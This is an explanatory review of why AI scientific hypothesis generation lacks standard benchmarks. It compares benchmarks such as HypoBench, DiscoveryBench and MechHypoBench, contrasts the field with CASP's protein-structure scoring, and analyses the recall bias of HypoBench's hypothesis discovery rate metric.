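# The lack of standard benchmarks for AI scientific hypothesis generation

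## What a scientific hypothesis is and what a benchmark needs

Hypothesis generation is the step in research where someone proposes an explanation for something unexplained. Scientists have always done this themselves, but many now also use large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that write replies to prompts. An LLM can write far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, so it matters which systems write good ones. Researchers usually compare AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. They have built dozens of benchmarks for hypothesis generation, but the field has no common dataset, metric or test environment.

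In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised this problem when they introduced their own benchmark. They also pointed out that researchers often confuse hypothesis generation with related activities. The two problems are connected, since people who mean different things by "hypothesis" are unlikely to agree on how to score one.

### Hypotheses, predictions, questions and ideas

A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. On many solid catalysts, the reaction happens only at particular spots on the surface, called active sites. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces its subject with the example of a catalytic reaction that slows over time. A researcher may hypothesize that molecules progressively block the active sites, leaving fewer free for the reaction.

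A scientific hypothesis is a proposed explanation of a phenomenon that further observation or experiment could count for or against. If a reaction slows and a chemist proposes that something is blocking the catalyst, the slowing is the phenomenon and the blocking is the hypothesis. "The reaction slows because catalysts get tired" has the form of an explanation, but it isn't a hypothesis because no measurement could distinguish a tired catalyst from a slow one.

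"Why does the reaction slow down?" is a research question, because it names a phenomenon without explaining it. A prediction follows from a hypothesis. *When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* (Betts, Hadley and colleagues, 2021) describes the two as halves of an if-then sentence. For example, if molecules are blocking the catalyst's sites, then burning them off should restore the lost speed. Predictions also separate rival hypotheses. Heat can fuse a catalyst's tiny metal particles into larger ones with less surface, which would explain the slowdown just as well. If that is the cause, burning off deposits should do little.

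A research idea is a proposal for what to study or build, and it need not explain anything. For example, "try a catalyst with wider pores" could be a good idea even if the chemist is wrong about why the old catalyst slowed down. Chemists would judge it by making the new catalyst and testing it.

In practice, scientists use the term more loosely. Betts and colleagues criticize "descriptive hypotheses", which state an expected result with the word "hypothesize" in front of it. They read 268 articles in ecology and evolution and found a hypothesis with a mechanism in the abstract or introduction of only 26%. Xie and colleagues sampled papers from high-impact natural-science journals and report that 70.2% set out to deliver a mechanism. The two figures come from different fields, and the first covers explanations announced at the start of a paper while the second covers explanations offered by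 the end. If both are roughly right, many papers contain an explanation that they never present as a hypothesis, so anyone building a benchmark from published papers has to reconstruct it. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Before the Action*, using an LLM to derive hypotheses from finished reports, because the hypotheses that people entertain during research often go unrecorded.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hypothesis. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (2025) includes predictions as well as explanations. Zhong and colleagues do too, provided that the claim rests on the facts supplied and that later testing could verify it. *From Philosophy to NLU*, by Wu and Rajtmajer, found that language-processing research uses the word for loose ideas, claims taken from finished papers and whole research proposals. Systems also take different inputs,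 including keywords, a research goal, a dataset or a passage of background text. A program that writes one explanatory sentence from a spreadsheet and a program that turns a few keywords into a multi-page proposal are therefore both said to generate hypotheses, and it is hard to see how one scoring rule could suit both.

### The formal definition

Liu and colleagues take the narrow view, that a hypothesis explains, and write the task as

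$$Q, D, L_Q \rightarrow H$$

The task is to produce an explanation in ordinary language, given a phenomenon, a dataset and the relevant literature. This formulation assumes that the data are generated according to $y = f(z)$ and $z = g(x)$.

| Symbol | Meaning | Catalyst example |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | The phenomenon to understand | The reaction slows over time |
| $D$ | The dataset, made up of observations $x$ and outcomes $y$ | The log of a few hundred runs |
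| $x$ | One raw observation | A technician's notes on one run, including the look of the surface |
| $y$ | The outcome that goes with it | Whether that run was fast or slow |
| $z$ | The hidden features that determine the outcome | How many active sites are covered |
| $g$ | The step from raw observation to features | Inferring from a darkened surface that deposits cover it |
| $f$ | The rule from features to outcome | The more sites covered, the slower the run |
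| $L_Q$ | Literature on the phenomenon | Earlier papers on this catalyst |
| $H$ | The features, put into words that people can understand | "Molecules block the active sites" |

The system receives $x$ and $y$ but not $z$. The data has no column labeled "sites covered", so the system has to work out from the technician's notes that coverage is the variable to examine. Liu and colleagues regard this as the main difference between their task and earlier ones that start from ready-made variables. The literature is optional, and some of their datasets have none.

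The formula is looser than the definition in words, because any rule $f$ that gets from some feature to the right outcome satisfies it. If $z$ is the number of hours the catalyst has been in use, the rule "older catalysts are slower" fits the formula and predicts well but explains nothing. Betts and colleagues illustrate why this matters with snowshoe hares, which are white in winter and brown in summer. A model that learned from winter data that white hares survive would fail badly in summer, while someone who understood that hares survive by matching their background would be right in both seasons. Accuracy on more data of the same sort cannot distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues partly address this by also testing on data from other sources, and Xie and colleagues by asking what would happen under changed conditions.

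Liu and colleagues also restrict the outcome $y$ to categories, such as fast and slow, and leave open-ended discovery to future work.

### Three hard cases

Liu and colleagues give a proposed alternative to the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, as an example of a research idea that is not a hypothesis. That seems right, but designs usually come with a reason, and the reason can be a hypothesis. Wu and Rajtmajer reprint the output of a system called SciMON, which proposed a new component for software that turns plain questions into database queries. According to the background text SciMON received, the existing component handled the question's syntax poorly. The new component is a research idea, but the claim that the old one makes mistakes because it loses the syntax would be a hypothesis, and someone could test it without building the new component.

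A claim that an effect is absent, such as "Pretreating the catalyst makes no difference to how quickly it slows," is testable but explains nothing on its own. It is a prediction, close to what statisticians call a null hypothesis, a statement of no difference. People often call such claims hypotheses anyway. For example, one social-science dataset that Wu and Rajtmajer describe lists as a hypothesis the statement that social media use has little or no association with bad mental health. A claim about an absence is a hypothesis in the full sense when it explains an effect by a missing cause, as in "The catalyst slows because the gas contains no hydrogen to strip the deposits off."

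Suppose the chemist fits a curve and finds that the reaction rate halves every forty hours. The fitted equation is precise, testable and useful for deciding when to replace the catalyst, but it describes the decline without giving a mechanism. Methodologists distinguish description from explanation, and *Description, prediction and causation*, on research into child development, treats describing, predicting and explaining as separate goals of science. Scientists do not keep these goals apart in everyday speech. *The creation of phenomena in interactive biorobotics* notes that people may call a bare regularity a hypothesis, such as the claim that a live starling tends to look where a nearby robotic starling is looking.

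Xie and colleagues require a mechanistic hypothesis to describe the processes that produce the phenomenon and the conditions under which they operate. That is arguably too strict as a definition of hypotheses in general. Liu and colleagues give the example that planets orbit the sun, which explains where the planets appear in the sky but not what keeps them moving. A reasonable middle position is that a hypothesis must assert something beyond a summary of the measurements, as an equation with a term for the share of free sites does and the forty-hour curve does not.

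### What a benchmark has to contain

Many recent systems are agents, which are LLMs that act in steps, using tools such as code or search and reading the results before continuing. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a budget. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together. The harness's effect on the score can be large. Xie and colleagues ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in two commercial harnesses on the same tasks, and on the easier ones it scored 41.4% in Codex and 49.2% in Claude Code.

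A benchmark for such systems has three parts: the tasks and data, the metric, and the execution environment. Even for simpler tests of LLMs, consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with which the US standards agency NIST sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026.

For the catalyst, the *tasks and data* would start with a statement of the phenomenon and a table of measurements. The table could follow the chemistry example of Xie and colleagues, in which each row gives the concentration of the reactant, the state of the catalyst's surface, any pretreatment, the stage of the reaction and the measured response. The first four columns correspond to general roles: the factor under study, its context, the history of the system and the phase of the process. Without the surface column, a system could only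 guess about blocked sites. Most benchmarks also hold back a reference, a hypothesis with which the makers compare the answers and which may not be the only good one. Here the reference would be the blocked sites, and the makers would have to decide whether an answer about fused particles is wrong or merely different.

The *metric* turns an answer into a score. Comparing the words will not work, because "by-products cover the surface" and "molecules block the active sites" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no vocabulary. One alternative is an LLM judge, an LLM that rates or compares the outputs of other systems. Anthropic's guide lists the trade-offs: automatic checks in code are cheap and repeatable but fail valid answers that take an unexpected form; LLM judges can score free text but vary from run to run and need calibration against people; and human experts are the gold standard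 but are slow and expensive.

Xie and colleagues score the consequences of a hypothesis instead of its wording. They hold back pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, such as the same reaction over a fresh surface and over a used one. A second LLM reads the hypothesis, without seeing the data, and estimates the probability that the response would fall, stay the same or rise. The score is the share of pairs for which the direction it rates most likely is correct. The agent that wrote the hypothesis doesn't make these estimates, because it could rely on things it noticed in the data but never wrote down. The score still depends on an LLM, so a good hypothesis can lose points if the second model reads it poorly.

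The *execution environment* is the software, data and simulators that the agent can use during the test. For the catalyst task, it would include a way to analyze the table and a time limit, which Xie and colleagues set at thirty minutes. The benchmark's makers would also have to decide whether the agent can search the web, where it might find the paper the task came from. The model may also remember the paper from its training, so Xie and colleagues replace the original technical terms in the data. The largest choice is whether the agent can run new experiments. If the table contains no run with a cleaned catalyst, an agent that can only read the table may be unable to tell blocked sites from fused particles. An agent with a simulated reactor can burn off the deposits and check the result, but then the score also depends on how well it plans experiments.

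### What people want from a hypothesis

All of this presupposes an idea of what a good hypothesis is, and there is even less agreement about that. In *Large Language Models* (2024), economists list what makes a hypothesis good as an open question. Five qualities come up repeatedly: the hypothesis explains the data, is probably true, is new, is testable, and is worth pursuing.

Researchers rank these criteria differently. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, hold that a scientific idea needs both novelty and value, since new ideas without value are arbitrary and valuable ones without novelty are redundant. Liu and colleagues put explanatory power first and treat novelty as a separate and often subjective matter. In their example, a student who wants to know why a college rejected them doesn't need an original answer. The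 same is true of a plant engineer who wants to know why a reactor is slowing down. A chemist hoping to publish also needs novelty, because a hypothesis such as "molecules block the active sites" may be true and testable but too familiar to be worth writing up.

Test results also show some trade-off between novelty and probable truth. Liu and colleagues had an LLM judge rate hypotheses from one to five on novelty and on plausibility. When GPT-4o-mini worked from published papers alone, its hypotheses averaged 4.14 for plausibility and 2.11 for novelty. When it worked from data and repeatedly revised its hypotheses after wrong predictions, plausibility fell to 3.83 and novelty rose to 2.97. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern. The trade-off is not strict, because a method that combined papers with data scored higher on both than papers alone with the same model, at 4.22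 for plausibility and 2.69 for novelty. Liu and colleagues did not check these ratings against human ones and call them preliminary. They report the two ratings separately and do not propose how to weigh one against the other.

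## Many benchmarks and no shared standard

Automated hypothesis generation is older than LLMs. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson argued that the published literature contains "undiscovered public knowledge", connections that nobody has noticed because nobody has read the relevant papers together. Researchers then wrote programs to search for such connections, and needed a way to tell the good finds from the bad ones. *Dyport* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for biomedical systems, described a critical need for evaluation methods that work on a large scale.

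The field now has many benchmarks, but it lacks a standard one that different groups use in the same way, which would let readers compare systems from different papers.

### Ten benchmarks

Researchers often present a new benchmark as the first of its kind. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) introduced the "first comprehensive benchmark" for data-driven discovery, the search for hypotheses in existing datasets. In March 2025, *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues) reported that the field had no dedicated benchmark for finding research hypotheses and offered the first large-scale one, built from 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines. A month later, *HypoBench* (Liu and colleagues, a different group) also claimed a first. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claimed the first systematic framework for testing whether a model can find several explanations of the same observations, and *AstaBench* (Bragg,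 D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) claimed the first suite that covers scientific research as a whole. In October 2026, *MechHypoBench* (Xie and colleagues) claimed the first benchmark for mechanistic hypotheses drawn from data.

Each claim to be first is defensible because it has a qualifier that excludes the earlier work. But six such claims in a little over two years suggest that most groups define the task themselves instead of extending another group's definition.

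The table below compares these six with four others. Zhong and colleagues built HypoArena. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025) introduced TruthHypo, a biomedical test, and *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduced OpenHypBench. The LiveIdeaBench row is based on Shahhosseini and colleagues' description.

| Benchmark | Input | Output | Scoring | Can an agent act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
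| *DiscoveryBench*, 2024 | A goal, one or more datasets and notes on them | One hypothesis | An LLM judge compares it with a reference | Yes, by analyzing the data |
| LiveIdeaBench, 2024 | A keyword or other short prompt | Research ideas | A panel of LLM judges rates them | No |
| ResearchBench, 2025 | A research question, a survey of earlier work and candidate papers | Chosen papers, a hypothesis and a ranking of hypotheses | Agreement with the source paper at each step | No |
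| HypoBench, 2025 | Labeled examples, some with literature | A list of hypotheses | Recovery of planted hypotheses, accuracy on new examples, LLM ratings | No |
| TruthHypo, 2025 | Biomedical entities, with or without papers and a database of linked facts | A relation between the entities | Accuracy and F1, a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms | No |
| HypoSpace, 2025 | Observations of a small artificial system | Many hypotheses | A program counts the valid, distinct and missing ones | No |
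| AstaBench, 2025 | Eleven sets of research tasks | Anything from a short answer to a full report with code | LLM judges or programs, with the cost of each run | Yes, with code and a paper search |
| HypoArena, 2026 | The facts of a case without its conclusion | One or more hypotheses with support for each | An LLM judge compares the answers of two systems | Some runs use an agent, but the evidence is fixed |
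| MechHypoBench, 2026 | A table of measurements | A mechanism in free text | What the mechanism implies under hidden conditions | Yes, by analyzing the data |
| OpenHypBench, 2026 | Data generated from hidden mechanisms | Claims about the data | A check against the hidden mechanisms | Yes, by analyzing the data |

No two benchmarks in the table use both the same input and the same scoring. The best system in the *DiscoveryBench* paper scored 25%, and the best one on HypoBench's hardest artificial tasks recovered 38.8% of the planted hypotheses. These results don't show which system is better, because the tasks, the models and the meaning of the percentage all differ.

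Five of the ten benchmarks let an agent work on the problem (last column), but in most of these it can only analyze data that the makers supply. AstaBench goes furthest, since some of its tasks require the agent to design and run experiments in software. None of the ten lets an agent collect new measurements from the physical world.

AstaBench also reuses existing benchmarks. DiscoveryBench is one of its eleven components, and several others come from other groups. Bragg and colleagues slightly modified some of the datasets, so AstaBench scores may not be directly comparable with those in the original papers.

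### Two meanings of "open"

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table that classifies competing benchmarks, but these tables contradict one another.

Zhong and colleagues mark DiscoveryBench and HypoBench as not accepting open hypotheses, while Xie and colleagues mark both as using open-form hypotheses. They define "open" differently: Zhong and colleagues call a task open if several different answers could be valid, and Xie and colleagues call it open if the system answers in free text instead of filling in a fixed form.

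DiscoveryBench is open-ended only in that a system can phrase its answer however it likes. Each task takes a finding from a published study, such as that socioeconomic status affects college completion more for women than for men, and hides one part of it. In this example, the system's goal is to work out how the effect differs between the sexes. Every goal is designed to have only one answer. Labelling the benchmark "open-ended" would therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether a system can propose rival explanations, and labelling it "not open-ended" would mislead someone who wants to test free writing.

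Other entries in the two tables are harder to reconcile. Zhong and colleagues mark DiscoveryBench as not covering several domains, while Xie and colleagues count six fields. The *DiscoveryBench* paper lists sociology, biology, humanities, economics, engineering and meta-science. Both tables treat ResearchBench as open, but in one of its steps the system has to pick out the earlier papers that inspired a finding, and only those the source paper drew on count as correct.

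In both tables, the new benchmark is the only one with a tick in every column that uses ticks. The people who built it also chose the columns, so such tables are better evidence of what their makers care about than of how the benchmarks compare.

### What surveys of the field report

Shahhosseini and colleagues describe the problem most directly, writing that most studies define their own evaluation metrics, so nobody can reproduce the results or compare them across benchmarks. As evidence, they list eight benchmarks for scientific idea generation, which test very different tasks. In ResearchCodeBench, an LLM writes code for a recently published method, and novelty is not scored. In Matter-of-Fact, the system only judges whether a claim is feasible and does not generate anything.

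Measures of novelty can define it differently. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe one that counts an idea as novel if it is far from earlier abstracts, and another that counts it as novel if a database of scientific facts does not contain it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* that part of the problem is a confusion of goals. They distinguish research, which tests and refines claims, from discovery, which introduces new ones, and object that surveys often discuss the two together. Benchmarks for autonomous research mostly reward a correct process and a finished workflow, so a system that repeats a standard analysis without error can be scored on the same scale as one that finds something new.

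*From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) reviews metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference. These metrics suit hypothesis generation badly because they assume a single correct answer. The survey lists fair and reliable metrics as an open challenge. *LLM4SR* (2025), another survey, reports that accurate benchmarks for discovery tend to be small because they depend on experts, and it found no clear way to make them larger without losing accuracy.

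Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process, mainly in computing. Developers released code for 83% of the systems, but released the random seeds or logs that an outsider needs to reproduce a run for only 38%. They reported a method for checking novelty for only 38%. These figures are approximate, because two people coding the same papers agreed less often about novelty than about released material. Even so, the low share with seeds or logs means that an outsider could not produce a comparable score after the fact for most of these systems.

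In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize current evaluations for emphasizing whether an agent completed its task and whether the output was correct, while giving less attention to the evidence behind the output and where it came from. Five of this survey's six authors also worked on the one by Zhang and colleagues, so the two should not count as fully independent opinions.

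### Why no standard has formed

Some of the fragmentation is normal for a young field, but several obstacles are specific to hypothesis generation and would not go away with time alone.

Scientists write papers after they have reached a conclusion, but a benchmark for hypothesis generation needs to present what was known before it. Zhong and colleagues had to reconstruct this for each of HypoArena's 988 cases. For scientific cases, an LLM merges literature from before the discovery into one account. For cases such as accident investigations, it keeps the measurements and times and removes the verdicts. Another LLM then checks whether the text reveals the answer. Experts reviewed 60 of the results, and 92% met every criterion. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the process does not recover exactly what the investigators knew at the time.

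ResearchBench also started from finished papers, but used an LLM to split each one into a question, a background survey, the inspirations and the hypothesis. Five doctoral students checked 62 of these breakdowns and found errors in the inspirations or the hypothesis in five, along with six minor problems. Both procedures seem reasonably accurate, but two groups that start from the same paper can end up with different tasks, and neither version is official.

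The explanation for real data is rarely certain. One of HypoBench's real tasks concerns why people retweet some messages and not others. Nobody has a complete list of the reasons, so Liu and colleagues could not measure what share of them a system had found. They instead measured whether the hypotheses helped an LLM predict the outcome, and used artificial data to measure the share of true hypotheses found.

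*Searching for What Matters* makes the more general point that observational data do not show what would have happened if someone had intervened, so they cannot settle every claim about causes. OpenHypBench therefore starts with a public dataset and adds known mechanisms of seven types. One is Simpson's reversal, in which a trend holds within each subgroup but reverses in the combined data.

Artificial data come with a known correct answer but are tidier than real data. Xie and colleagues try to combine a known answer with realistic data by taking real datasets and generating the responses from mechanisms described in papers. This keeps the gaps and odd groupings of real data, but the responses still come from a formula that someone wrote. Research groups differ in how much artificiality they accept, and there is no obvious correct amount.

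Researchers also disagree about which quality to measure. Some prioritize explanatory power and others insist on novelty, while Chen and colleagues measure coverage, the share of valid explanations a system finds. If ten hypotheses fit the observations and a model proposes the same one ten times, every answer is valid but its coverage is only a tenth. Whether that is good enough depends on what the user needs. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmark as a diagnostic, not a leaderboard, so they are not proposing a common standard.

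Experiments would settle many of these disputes, but they are slow and each applies to a single field. Shahhosseini and colleagues point out that only some fields have simulators or laboratories that a benchmark could use. One system they describe, Google's AI co-scientist, went through laboratory tests in three biomedical areas, including new uses for existing drugs, but those tests cannot score a hypothesis about a catalyst.

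Repeating an analysis of existing data can also take a lot of work. For DiscoveryBench, replicating a published result took up to 90 hours for a single dataset, and about 30% of attempts failed. A search for published code instead began with 785 entries in a public repository, of which three passed all the checks. Copyright can also keep outsiders from repeating a full evaluation. *InquiTree* (2026) turns papers into branching research problems that an agent explores over many turns. Its evaluation uses 30 papers, but the public release covers only the 18 that are open access.

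Agents are also hard to compare because the tools they use change. An agent that searches the web today will find papers that did not exist last year. Bragg and colleagues found no large, controlled search tool in existing benchmark suites, so it was unclear whether a winning agent was more capable or had better access to information. They built a search tool that hides papers published after a set date, so agents tested a year apart can search the same collection. Scores also depend on spending. An agent can often raise its score by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer, but few benchmarks record the cost.

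Finally, papers that introduce new methods tend to introduce new benchmarks too. *Searching for What Matters* presents both a method for finding hypotheses and the benchmark that evaluates it. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) introduces a system that learns to propose hypotheses and a benchmark called DFM-Bench, and it uses its own panel of 27 reviewers with medical or bioscience training. A new benchmark can be justified, as when DFM-Bench assesses how hypotheses change over successive revisions, which most older benchmarks don't measure. But a benchmark designed alongside a method is likely to favor what that method does well, and groups with other methods have little incentive to adopt it.

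### What made a standard possible for protein structures

Structural biology is a useful comparison. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and researchers have long tried to predict the shape from the sequence. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. Laboratories give the organizers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have worked out but not released, or expect to work out soon. Teams submit their predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures.

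The best-known CASP metric is the global distance test, or GDT_TS:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of the measured one, after a program has aligned the two structures as closely as it can. If 40% of the amino acids are within one ångström, 60% within two, 80% within four and all within eight, the prediction scores 70. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4. Because every team had worked on the same hidden structures, other researchers could immediately see how large an advance it was.

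Four conditions made this possible, and hypothesis generation meets them unevenly.

| Condition | In CASP | In hypothesis generation |
|---|---|---|
| One measurable answer | The measured structure | Only where the benchmark's makers generated the data |
| Answer withheld from entrants | Laboratories delay release until the predictions are in | Possible with generated data, but unreliable with published papers |
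| An agreed metric | GDT_TS, in use since 1998, with others beside it | None |
| Independent assessors | Scientists outside the competing teams | Rare, since makers usually run the tests themselves |

The second and fourth conditions are mostly a matter of organization. ResearchBench uses only papers from 2024 onward to keep answers out of models' training data. That was sensible in early 2025, but models trained since then have probably seen many of those papers. The benchmark is designed to extract newer papers automatically over time, but this changes the test, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable. CASP's proteins change every round too, but all the teams predict the same ones in the same months. Hypothesis benchmarks could copy that. Laboratories could set aside unpublished findings for a round of testing, and people with no system in the contest could judge the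 results.

Hypothesis generation lacks a standard metric largely because its questions often have no single correct answer. In the protein structure prediction contest CASP, the GDT_TS score works because the measured structure is the correct answer, so a prediction can be scored by how close it comes. Closeness to the hypothesis in a published paper is a weaker test, since another hypothesis may fit the evidence equally well or turn out to be better. CASP has a milder version of this problem because some molecules take more than one shape, and in 2022 it added a category for them. Further measurements can show which shapes occur, but deciding between hypotheses about a poorly understood phenomenon often requires an experiment that nobody has done yet.

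## Scoring against a known answer

CASP can score a predicted protein structure because a laboratory has measured the real one. The makers of a hypothesis benchmark can also create a known answer by choosing a rule, generating data from it, and asking a system to work out the hidden rule from the data.

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a very simple constructed case called Shoe Sales. Each example describes a customer by age, height, gender, hat color, shirt color, bag color and bag size, and gives the color of the shoes the customer bought. The hidden rule is that the shoes match the shirt. Because Zhou and colleagues wrote the rule, a system that proposes it is indisputably right.

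A benchmark's makers know for certain what produced the data only when they generated the data themselves. Xie and colleagues point out that a published explanation of real data may be only one reading of the evidence, and that using it as the answer key can reward a model for knowing the paper.

*DiscoveryBench*, an earlier benchmark of this kind, had 264 tasks from published papers and 903 artificial ones. It scored answers by facets rather than as simply right or wrong. Liu and colleagues based HypoBench's main metric for artificial data on this approach.

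### How HypoBench hides a rule

HypoBench contains 194 datasets in twelve domains. Seven domains use real data, such as pairs of headlines with a record of which one got more clicks. The other five use artificial data and account for 184 of the datasets because most come in many variants: 78 for predicting a vote from a tweet, 76 for predicting personal preferences from a tweet, 26 for college admission, three for shoe sales and one for sunlight in a marine ecosystem.

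The voting task shows how Liu and colleagues generate data:

1. An LLM proposes the outcomes: likely Democratic voter, likely Republican voter, and likely third-party voter or abstainer.
2. The LLM proposes four types of phrase that a political tweet might contain, such as a policy stance or a reaction to an event, and then five phrases of each type. One policy stance is "champions gun rights".
3. The LLM writes four templates with a gap for each type of phrase. A program fills the gaps with every combination, which gives 2,500 tweets.
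4. A logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features, assigns each tweet an outcome. Every phrase has a weight for each type of voter, and the type with the highest total wins.
5. A program turns the weights into sentences, such as "if the policy stance is X, the author is likely to be a Democratic voter". These sentences are the references.

The system is given only the tweets and the outcomes. It has to identify policy stances as relevant before it can determine how they affect the outcome. The weights are random, so supporting gun rights can count toward a Democratic vote.

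College admission and shoe sales use decision trees instead, which apply conditions one after another. A tree of depth two might admit students who have both an A in math and at least one publication. Liu and colleagues vary the difficulty of the admission task in four ways:

| Control | What changes | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | How many facts about the student affect the decision | 1, 5, 10, 15 |
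| Depth | How many conditions combine in one rule | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Noise | The share of decisions that a program flips at random | 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% |
| Distractors | How many irrelevant facts appear beside the relevant ones | 0, 3, 6, 10 |

The two tweet tasks add a fifth control, subtlety. In the easier version, the input lists the phrases, and in the harder one, they are part of the tweet's prose.

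### The hypothesis discovery rate

Liu and colleagues score the answers with the hypothesis discovery rate, or HDR, which is the product of two numbers. The feature discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the true features that the system found. Relationship correctness (RC) measures how well the system described the effect of the features it found:

$$\text{HDR} = \text{FDR} \cdot \text{RC}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \frac{|\hat{Z} \cap Z|}{|Z|}, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{|\hat{Z} \cap Z|}\sum_{z_i \in \hat{Z} \cap Z} M_r(z_i, \hat{f}, f)$$

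Here $Z$ is the set of true features, $\hat{Z}$ is the set the system proposed, and $M_r$ is an LLM judge's rating, for a given feature, of how well the proposed relationship $\hat{f}$ matches the true relationship $f$. The rating can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Suppose admission depends on four features: math grade, publications, recommendation letters and extracurricular activities. A system finds the first three. It describes the effects of the math grade and the publications correctly, so each gets a rating of 1. It says that strong letters help, but misses that they help only students with good English grades, and gets 0.5. Then

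$$\text{FDR} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.833, \qquad \text{HDR} = 0.75 \times 0.833 = 0.625$$

The number of features found cancels out when the two parts are multiplied, so HDR is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of true features, here 2.5 / 4. Each true feature scores between 0 and 1, and a missed feature scores 0.

GPT-4o judges both parts. For FDR, it is instructed to match hypotheses that mention any of the same input variables, whatever they claim about them. "Students with high math scores are rejected" therefore counts as finding the math feature even if the true rule admits those students, but it should then get 0 for the relationship.

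Scoring against a known answer still requires a judge, so Liu and colleagues compared the judge with two people on 100 pairs of hypotheses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether two hypotheses concern the same feature, the people agreed with each other at 0.80 and the judge agreed with them at 0.71. On the relationship, the figures were 0.86 and 0.64, and about a fifth of the judge's ratings differed from the human consensus by more than one step on a five-step scale. The judge is therefore weakest on relationships, where systems lose most of their points.

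### What happens when the rule gets harder

Most of the HDR results come from HypoGeniC, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced. An LLM reads ten examples and proposes some hypotheses, which go into a bank. The LLM then uses the leading hypotheses in the bank to predict the outcome of each new example. When too many of them fail on an example, it goes into a pool of failures. Once the pool is full, the LLM proposes new hypotheses to explain the failures, and the program keeps the hypotheses with the highest rewards. The reward for hypothesis $i$ is

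$$r_i = \text{accuracy}_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{|S_i|}}$$

where $S_i$ is the set of examples on which the program has tested the hypothesis, $t$ is the number of examples so far, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the second term. That term is larger for hypotheses with few tests, so a hypothesis that was unlucky early on gets another chance.

At the base difficulty, with one true feature and no noise or distractors, the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, recovered 93.8% of the true hypotheses, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, recovered 75.0%. At depths three and four, all the models' scores fell sharply, and DeepSeek, still the best, reached 38.8%. DeepSeek's score also fell to 40.0% with noise and 38.3% with distractors.

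The decline was uneven. Moving from one condition to two raised Qwen's score from 81.3% to 93.8% and Llama's from 87.5% to 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models are better at capturing interactions between two features. The increases may also reflect coarse scoring. The four models' base scores are all multiples of 6.25 points, which is consistent with averaging four ratings in quarter-point steps. If the scores were calculated that way, changing one rating by one step would move a model's score by 6.25 points, and small differences between models would mean little.

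All four models date from 2024 or January 2025, so the fall to 38.8% is evidence about an older generation. The most recent model Liu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, averaged 0.52 on a subset of the artificial datasets. On the admission task it scored 1.00 at depth two, 0.45 at depth three and 0.25 at depth four. Much stronger models have come out since and may score far higher.

Models can also guess some hidden rules without seeing any data. Given only a description of the task, every model scored above 50% at base difficulty on college admission and shoe sales, but none reached 20% on the two tweet tasks, where random weights decide the outcome. Liu and colleagues then inverted the admission rules so that, for example, students with an F in math got in. All the models except GPT-4o-mini still found the simple inverted rules, but average scores fell below 15% on the more complex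 ones. A benchmark whose rules agree with common sense partly measures a model's prior assumptions, so the inverted versions better test whether it learned from the data.

### Extra guesses cost nothing

The HDR formula does not include the number of hypotheses a system proposes. In the admission example, a system that proposes three features, all correct, scores 0.625. A system that proposes the same three plus seventeen wrong ones gets the same score, though only 15% of its guesses are correct. That difference would matter a great deal to someone who had to test the hypotheses in a laboratory.

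Liu and colleagues acknowledge that HDR is oriented toward recall, so finding true hypotheses raises the score and proposing false ones does not lower it. The metric sets no limit on the number of guesses, but their experiments did. HypoGeniC kept a bank of 20 hypotheses, and the instructions to o3 asked for exactly 20. In the released software, ChicagoHAI's *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, users set the number of hypotheses to propose in the prompt.

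A limit of 20 is also high for these tasks. A customer in Shoe Sales has only seven attributes, and the voting task described above has only twenty phrases, so a system could mention every one. This probably explains the high feature discovery rate, which averaged between 0.93 and 0.98 for HypoGeniC, depending on the model, and 0.99 for o3. Relationship correctness was around 0.5 or below. The benchmark therefore tests whether a system can describe relationships, but hardly tests whether it can pick out what matters.

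The limit may also distort comparisons between methods. Two methods competing with HypoGeniC generated five hypotheses at a time and had feature discovery rates between 0.68 and 0.82. Some of HypoGeniC's lead could come from its longer list of hypotheses.

HypoBench's other main measure is accuracy in predicting new examples. By default, ChicagoHAI's package predicts with only the single best hypothesis, so wrong hypotheses elsewhere in the list don't lower this score either. A simple fix would be to report the share of proposed hypotheses that are correct alongside HDR, or to have every method propose the same number of hypotheses.

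### Running published mechanisms on real data

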